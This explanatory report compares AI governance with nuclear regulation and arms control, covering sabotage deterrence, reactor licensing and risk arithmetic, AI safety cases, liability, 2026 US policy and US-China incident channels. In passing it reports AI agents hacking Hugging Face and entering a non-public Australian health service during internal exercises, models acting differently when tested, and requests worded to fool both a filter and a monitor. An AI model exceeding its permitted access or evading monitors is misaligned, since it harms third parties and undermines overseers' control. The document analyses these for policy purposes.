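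A multinational version would rely less on secret attacks. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, and its member states would share remote off-switches that a large minority of them, perhaps 30%, could use to shut a site down. Individual states would keep the ability to destroy sites by force in case someone captured the organisation. This would address many of the objections about visibility and red lines, but the leading AI powers would first have to hand over the computing power that gives them their lead.

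*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes this threat in a draft treaty. Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. The attacks would have to stop once the danger was over. The paper argues that stating the threat openly makes it more effective and harder to misuse.

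Two of the original RAND critics have since proposed the opposite course of making AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and disperse and defend its own data centres. He argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War and recommend making the AI industry more resilient.

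By Wohlstetter's reasoning, protecting forces is stabilising when they can only retaliate. But an AI project might produce the means of winning, so a rival could see protecting it as preparation for a first strike. In the earlier example, the state's chance of a successful attack was about to fall, so it attacked even though the project was probably harmless. Mazarr's plan would be safest if both sides finished protecting their projects before either feared the other's, and if neither project then produced a decisive advantage.

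## The case for nuclear-style safety rules inside AI companies

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project does not make a government's own companies careful. Some researchers therefore look to civilian nuclear power. Private companies own most American reactors, as they do most frontier AI, but they may not start a reactor until a public regulator is satisfied that it is safe enough. Hatz found that research on applying this kind of regulation to AI is quite optimistic and fairly new, perhaps prompted by the European Union's AI Act and the creation of national AI safety institutes.

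The main rule these researchers propose is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its work keeps certain risks below a limit fixed in advance, and may not proceed if it can't. The rule matters most when evidence is scarce, because the side with the burden of proof loses if neither side can prove its case. In 1990, the Drell panel wanted a similar rule for American nuclear weapons.

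### Licences and layers of protection

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to own reactors under a government licence. For the next twenty years, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress ended this conflict of interest by splitting the agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975.

Under the traditional procedure, a company needs a permit to build a plant and then a licence to run it. At each stage it submits an analysis of how the plant would behave in specified accidents, such as a large break in a cooling pipe. The NRC's staff and an independent committee of experts look for weaknesses in the analysis. After the plant opens, NRC inspectors work full time at the site, and the commission can order the reactor to shut down.

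Reactor designers follow a principle called defence in depth, in which each layer of protection should hold if the one before it fails. The ceramic fuel traps most of the radioactive material, and sealed metal tubes surround the fuel. A steel vessel holds the tubes and their cooling water, and at most plants a thick concrete building encloses the vessel. Emergency pumps and generators can keep the fuel cool if the normal systems fail, and local authorities plan evacuations in case all these protections fail.

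### Calculating the risk of a meltdown

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, tried to estimate how likely a serious reactor accident was. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the work for the American government. His team used a method now called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts first list things that could go wrong, such as a broken pipe or a power cut. For each one, they draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system according to whether that system works. They then use fault trees to estimate each system's chance of failing from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and operators.

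Suppose that a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), that emergency cooling fails in one such case out of 100, and that the containment building fails in one meltdown out of ten. These numbers are invented. The chance of a meltdown by this route is then

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year

and the chance of a large release of radioactivity is one in a million. Analysts add up every route they can think of. As with the strong links in a nuclear weapon, multiplying is valid only if the layers fail independently, and the total leaves out any accident that nobody imagined.

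Rasmussen's team estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so if the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2.5%.

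The study was more useful for identifying the main dangers. It had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators focused on. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply.

### Reforms after Three Mile Island

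The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had noticed in time. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned colleagues that other crews might make a worse mistake, but nobody told the crew at Three Mile Island.

The reforms therefore dealt largely with people and information. The NRC required better training, clearer control rooms and more detailed emergency plans. Operators must now report the most serious events to the NRC within an hour and send written reports on a much wider range of events within 60 days. For the more significant events, NRC analysts calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed, which helps them learn from near misses. Historians can't make the same calculation for nuclear false alarms because they have no data on how often presidents and generals would make the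 wrong decision.

Nine months after the accident, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the companies' chief executives learn each other's results, and the industry's mutual insurer charges plants with better grades less. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that the companies accepted this because another meltdown at any plant might have turned the public against all of them.

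Peer pressure within the industry still needed a regulator's backing. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

Operators are also liable for accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator's insurance in effect pays the victims, whoever was at fault. American operators carry about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives each company a financial reason to care about the safety of other companies' reactors. But operators owe nothing beyond that total, and critics regard the cap as a subsidy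 because the public would probably pay the rest.

### A target of one in 10,000

In 1986 the NRC decided that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. For everyday use, American and international regulators adopted a simpler target for existing plants, at most one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. The world has about 440 power reactors, which gives

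440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 a year, or one event in roughly 23 years

So even if every plant met the target, a person who lived to 80 could expect to see three or four such accidents.

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the target implies about two damaged cores to date. But three major accidents have destroyed five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

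| | Target | Counting accidents | Counting reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in 20,000 reactor-years | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Reactor-years per event | 10,000 | about 6,700 | 4,000 |
| Years between events with 440 reactors | about 23 | about 15 | about 9 |

Counting a few smaller partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would make the record look worse. But the two earlier major accidents happened before the target was in general use. Even if the true rate were exactly on target, there would be about a 32% chance of three or more accidents, so the number of accidents is not strong evidence that the industry has missed the target.

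If the failures were independent, the chance of five or more damaged cores would be only about 5%, but those at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of all three reactors. The record suggests that the target is about the right order of magnitude for ordinary failures, and that regulators should worry most about events that defeat several layers of protection at once. The years since Fukushima add little evidence, because the chance of going 15 years without core damage at the target rate is about 52%.

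### Evidence about a new model

AI developers have no comparable record. By the same arithmetic as for weapons accidents, confirming an accident rate below one in 10,000 years from experience alone requires about 30,000 accident-free years of operation. The world's reactors together would take 68 years to accumulate that. Twenty frontier AI models in constant use would together take 1,500 years, and developers replace most models within a year or so.

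Nuclear engineers get around this by building their estimates from the failure rates of parts that have failed often enough to measure. A trained model is a large set of numbers, with no parts like pumps or valves whose failures anyone has counted. Hatz lists this "black box" nature and unclear safety goals among the reasons most researchers want to adapt nuclear regulation instead of copying it.

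Ordinary testing can't rule out rare dangerous responses. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no dangerous response, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03% for requests like those in the tests. For a model that handles 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to 30,000 dangerous responses a day. Real users also make requests that the testers did not think of, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

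The usual proposal is a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several ways to make one for AI. A developer can argue that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop the model if it tried, or that the model can be trusted not to try. Tests of a model's abilities may support the first argument, but that argument fails once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The third depends on understanding what a model is really trying to do.

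The argument from controls is the closest to reactor engineering because a developer can measure each control separately. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor misses 5%. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in 2,000 gets past both. But if one dangerous request in 200 is worded in a way that fools both, the combined failure rate is at least ten times that. Attackers will search for such wording, whereas reactor parts usually fail by accident, so multiplying the failure rates of separate controls is less reliable for AI than for a reactor.

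This lack of data is the strongest objection to a numerical limit for AI. A company could produce a tiny figure that no evidence supports, as contractors did when they put the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation at one in 100 billion. Safety cases could still be worth requiring, because a written argument gives outsiders specific assumptions to challenge. WASH-1400 was similarly useful because it identified weaknesses that regulators had neglected, even though its overall estimate was unreliable.

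### Limits that companies set for themselves

Several developers have already adopted something like an internal licensing rule. Their frameworks typically name a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will put in place before releasing a model with that ability. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, welcomed the voluntary frameworks of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for preventing catastrophic misuse, but thought that efforts to govern AI still lacked accountability and verification.

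However, the company itself sets the limit, judges the evidence and can change the rules. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company might reasonably think that holding back alone would achieve little, but if every company reasons this way, they all end up with safeguards as weak as those of the least careful company.

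Commercial pressure can also weaken rules that remain in place. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Nuclear operators face commercial pressure too, since an idle reactor costs its owner a great deal of money every day, but they have a regulator that can stop them from restarting it.

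### Incident reports and outside auditors

AI companies could share reports of accidents and near misses, as reactor operators do. Hatz's review includes a proposal by Ortega (2025) that developers decide ahead of time which events they must report. Otherwise, a company could decide after an embarrassing failure that it didn't count. Shared reports would also ease the shortage of data, though less than they do for reactors. When a valve fails at one reactor, operators with identical valves know exactly what to check, but a failure in one AI model may have no clear counterpart in the next.

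Several authors in the review want a single outside body with authority over a model's whole life, including development and testing. The natural time to check a reactor is just before it starts up, but an AI model can do harm long before its release. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that included an unreleased model hacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agent internally.

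Some authors suggest that private auditors should check a company's management and security under public supervision, while a government body carries out the most safety-critical tests of the models. The government would then rely less on auditors who want the company to hire them again.

A public regulator can also come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. In late 2001 the NRC's staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so inspectors could look for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about 1 cm thick to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner expense. In Japan, a parliamentary inquiry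 blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

AI regulators would probably be more vulnerable to capture than nuclear regulators, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Public reporting and a regulator with no duty to promote the industry would help. The United States took twenty years to separate the job of regulating nuclear power from the job of promoting it.

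### Liability for AI disasters

Cristian Trout (2024), whose proposal Hatz also reviews, would make the developer of a frontier model the only company liable for a catastrophe. Victims would not have to prove negligence, the liability would be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance.

Without compulsory insurance, a company can pay no more in damages than it owns. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A company worth that much could pay at most a fifth of the damage from a $7 trillion disaster, so its owners would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $1.4 trillion or $7 trillion. Insurance would cover only part of the shortfall, but an insurer could demand safer practices before covering a company.

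Insurers need data to set their prices, and they have none on AI catastrophes. Nuclear insurers had the same problem in 1957, when they would cover only $60 million per reactor and the government had to promise another $500 million.

The law is unsettled for now. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the AI acted autonomously. The outcome may show whether existing law makes a developer responsible for what its model does without instructions.

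### Binding and voluntary rules at the end of 2026

| Measure | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents |
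| American executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Give the government early access to advanced models |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| Microsoft's draft code of conduct, September 2026 | Company draft | Put human control above the model's other aims |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Keep the ability to shut models down; obey federal shutdown orders |

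No American agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. President Trump's June order offers security agencies a month of early access to the most capable systems but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

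The government can also restrict AI models through export controls. In the same month, the Commerce Department used them to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the episode, which shows that the government can quickly interrupt a model's use. But export controls are a crude substitute for safety regulation, since they restrict who may use a model without setting a standard it must meet.

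On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

In December the companies each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board oversight is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim" to have an independent committee review their compliance by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,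 notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although her own firm sells AI assessments.

Supporters of self-regulation can point to INPO. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies, like nuclear operators, are hostages of one another and could follow the nuclear industry's example. AI companies do share a reputation, but INPO's members could already lose their licences, whereas the accord's signatories mainly risk embarrassment unless the accord leads to the future "laws or regulations" it vaguely mentions.

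Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, has drafted a code for its own models. Under the draft, described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than break the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Auditors can learn what to look for from a written rule like this, as they can from a reactor's operating manual, but a company still has to show that its models follow it.

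Congress could make some of these promises compulsory. On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The homeland security secretary could order developers to take these steps if a system could cause catastrophic harm. A federal cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. Another House bill would provide for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). At the end of September, however, Congress was still deadlocked over AI, and the president still opposed federal legislation.

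The kill-switch bill would give the government something like the NRC's power to close a plant, but not its power to withhold a licence until the owner has shown that the plant is safe. The bill would therefore depend on officials recognising the danger in time and on the switch working. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Defying an order for 30 days could bring fines of $600 million, or 2% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September. A company that expected to lose the lead if it was delayed by a month might defy the order and pay the fine.

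## The case for hotlines and verified limits between rival states

A licensing law protects people only from projects in the country that passed it. To reduce the danger from a rival's projects without threatening sabotage, a government has to reach some agreement with the rival. The United States and the Soviet Union made many such agreements while each had thousands of warheads ready to use against the other.

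Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic defence of this approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They used "arms control" for any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. The enemies don't have to trust each other, as long as they both want to avoid some outcomes, such as a war that starts by mistake. The easiest agreements to reach are confidence-building measures. These are usually voluntary steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test. Limits on weapons are harder to negotiate because they usually need verification, meaning agreed ways to check that each side keeps its commitments.

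### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt at nuclear arms control was also the most ambitious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations atomic energy commission, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and setting up controls later. The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

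The Baruch and Gromyko plans put inspection and disarmament in opposite orders, and each left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before they could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Stalin might have rejected any plan that stopped his own programme, so a better proposal might also have failed. The same problem would arise with AI if the leading country had to slow down before it could check what the others were doing.

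### Ways to warn an enemy

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first offered a settlement. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened ten weeks later. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think.

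The hotline's best-documented use was in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the aircraft were joining the war. The hotline made communication faster, but leaders could use it to threaten as well as to reassure. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

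In the Accidents Agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed which events they would warn each other about. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if they could create a risk of war. Each also had to announce in advance any missile test that would extend beyond its own territory towards the other.

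Little public evidence shows how well this worked. In October 1986, after a fire on the Soviet missile submarine K-219 in the Atlantic, Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. But the Americans apparently did not notify the Soviets of their own false alarm in November 1979. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter five days later that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

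Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met privately every year to review complaints. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were much rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better political relations can't fully explain the decline, since relations had been very bad in the early 1980s. But the agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

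In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange routine notices day and night. Between 2011 and early 2023, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone, or nearly six a day. Regular traffic keeps the staff in practice, but notices must still reach the people watching the radar. Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 did not. In 2013 the two countries extended the link to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. That warning is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, and Russia responded by denying responsibility.

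### Treaties that limited weapons

| Treaty | Limit on each side | Main means of checking | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences at two sites, later one | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
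| START I, 1991 | 6,000 strategic warheads, under the treaty's counting rules | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Each side used its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Verification had exposed the violation quickly, but Moscow admitted it only in 1989, after six years of American pressure, and then dismantled the radar.

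The INF Treaty went much further by banning an entire class of missiles. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and American inspectors were living outside a Soviet missile factory to check what came out of it. A complete ban is easier to verify than a limit, because finding a single forbidden missile proves a violation.

New START weakened well before it expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders jointly declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. China has always refused three-way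 talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Treaties caused only part of the decline, since the end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for having so many. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without verification. Arms control seems to work best when both sides already want fewer weapons, but inspections can give them the confidence to make cuts.

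### When rivals shared safety technology

A state may also want its rival's weapons to be safer. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology. In the early 1960s, American officials shared the idea behind PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. In the 1990s, American and Russian laboratories worked closely to secure Russia's nuclear material. But in the same decade the United States decided against helping China with PALs, and after 2001 it gave Pakistan only limited help.

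Ding's explanation depends partly on how complex the technology is. A government can share a simple idea in a speech or at a conference, but sharing a complex system takes long cooperation between specialists, because much of what they know is not written down. The supplier then worries about revealing its own designs, and the recipient worries about revealing its weapons' weaknesses or receiving equipment with a hidden switch. Contacts between scientists can build enough trust to overcome these worries, as they did between American and Russian laboratories.

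The same distinction probably applies to AI. A company could publish a list of tests for dangerous abilities at little risk. Helping a rival monitor its most advanced model would be much harder, since both sides might have to reveal how their systems work. Some safety methods also make a model more useful, so sharing them could help a competitor.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no way to verify compliance. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites the researcher Lora Saalman, who considers the agreement important common ground even though both countries seem to be bringing AI further into their nuclear systems.

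In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September, officials held their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments promised another exchange by November and a communication channel for AI incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The White House, which calls all AI "super intelligence", named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

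Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies these arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they neither restrain AI development nor include enforcement. They were also vague. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

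OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia is an American ally, but a Chinese ministry that found an American model in its network might well suspect an attack.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese version, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general. It reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to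 remain under human control, but it mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

It is less clear whether officials held the separate exchange they had promised for November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the summit, Bessent expected talks in Shenzhen to cover shared testing methods and the alert channel. Neither his later account nor the Chinese one describes such talks or any agreement on testing. By early December, ten weeks after the September announcement, the AI channel apparently still had no public rules. The United States and the Soviet Union took the same amount of time to open the 1963 hotline. Trump and Xi are due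 to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The two countries kept competing throughout. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

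Other governments have tried a wider agreement. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, 2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call may help companies agree on what an alert should contain, but it can't reassure the United States and China about each other.

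### Whether anyone would answer

More detailed proposals came in September 2026 from two participants in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's strategically important infrastructure or its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, sensors and networks that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments would not use the term for different levels of autonomy. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, which one government could use to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.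 Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

China's record with the existing military hotline is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response. That decision may take days, but two automated cyber systems could escalate a conflict within minutes.

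Suppose a Chinese AI system breaks into an American military network, and American officials think there is a 40% chance that Beijing ordered it. They expect China to offer an innocent explanation within an hour 90% of the time if the intrusion was an accident, and 60% of the time if it was deliberate, since a guilty government might lie. An explanation would lower their estimate of the chance that it was deliberate only to 31%, but silence would raise it to 73%. If they knew that China rarely answers quickly, say 20% of the time after an accident and 10% after a deliberate intrusion, silence would raise the estimate only to 43%.

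A hotline that one side answers only sometimes could therefore make an accident look like an attack. Regular use would help, as it did for the risk reduction centres, because each side would learn how quickly the other normally replies. Technical records supporting an explanation would help even more. If a guilty government could fake them only 10% of the time, they would lower the estimated chance that the incident was a deliberate attack from 40% to 7%.

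### Three inspections or seven

Sharing evidence has risks of its own, as the superpowers found when they tried to ban nuclear tests. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered to allow three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that the number mattered because inspectors had to visit suspicious sites but might also use the visits to spy. Seismographs alone could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that needed intrusive inspections.

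In a hypothetical year when seismographs detected ten suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union and one was a secret test, inspectors would have had a 30% chance of finding it with three visits and a 70% chance with seven. If three were tests, the chances of finding at least one would have been 71% and 99%. Seven inspections were clearly better for detecting cheating, but nobody could calculate how much uncertainty the United States should accept or how much spying the Soviet Union should tolerate.

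Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) centres on this conflict. A state needs to see enough to be sure that its rival is complying, but the rival can't safely reveal so much that it becomes easier to attack. If the United States would not sign without a 70% chance of catching a single test, and the Soviet Union would not allow more than three visits, no agreement was possible with ten suspicious tremors to check. Better seismographs could have made one possible by reducing the ten tremors to four, because three visits would then have given a 75% chance.

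Daley doubts that technology will solve the problem so neatly for AI. Better methods of analysing a data centre's records would reveal more hidden training, but also more trade and military secrets, so the country under inspection would want to hand over less. That would leave its rival less certain, and opponents of the agreement there could demand still more access.

### Declaring a training run

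Daley examines a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, and allow monitoring of it. A run that didn't meet both conditions would break the agreement. Neither side would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would receive limited reports on how these operators used their chips and compare the reports with inventories of each country's chips. If something didn't match, the secretariat could ask for supervised access to the site. Special hardware might eventually prove what a chip had been doing without revealing training details. The two governments would agree in advance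 on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

The inventories would have to be very accurate. Take a threshold of 10^26 operations and chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that rate in practice. A run at the threshold would need

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

which is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If a country had a million such chips, an error of only 3% in its inventory could hide enough of them. If better training methods cut the computing needed for the same model by two-thirds, about 10,000 chips would do, and the run would also fall below the threshold.

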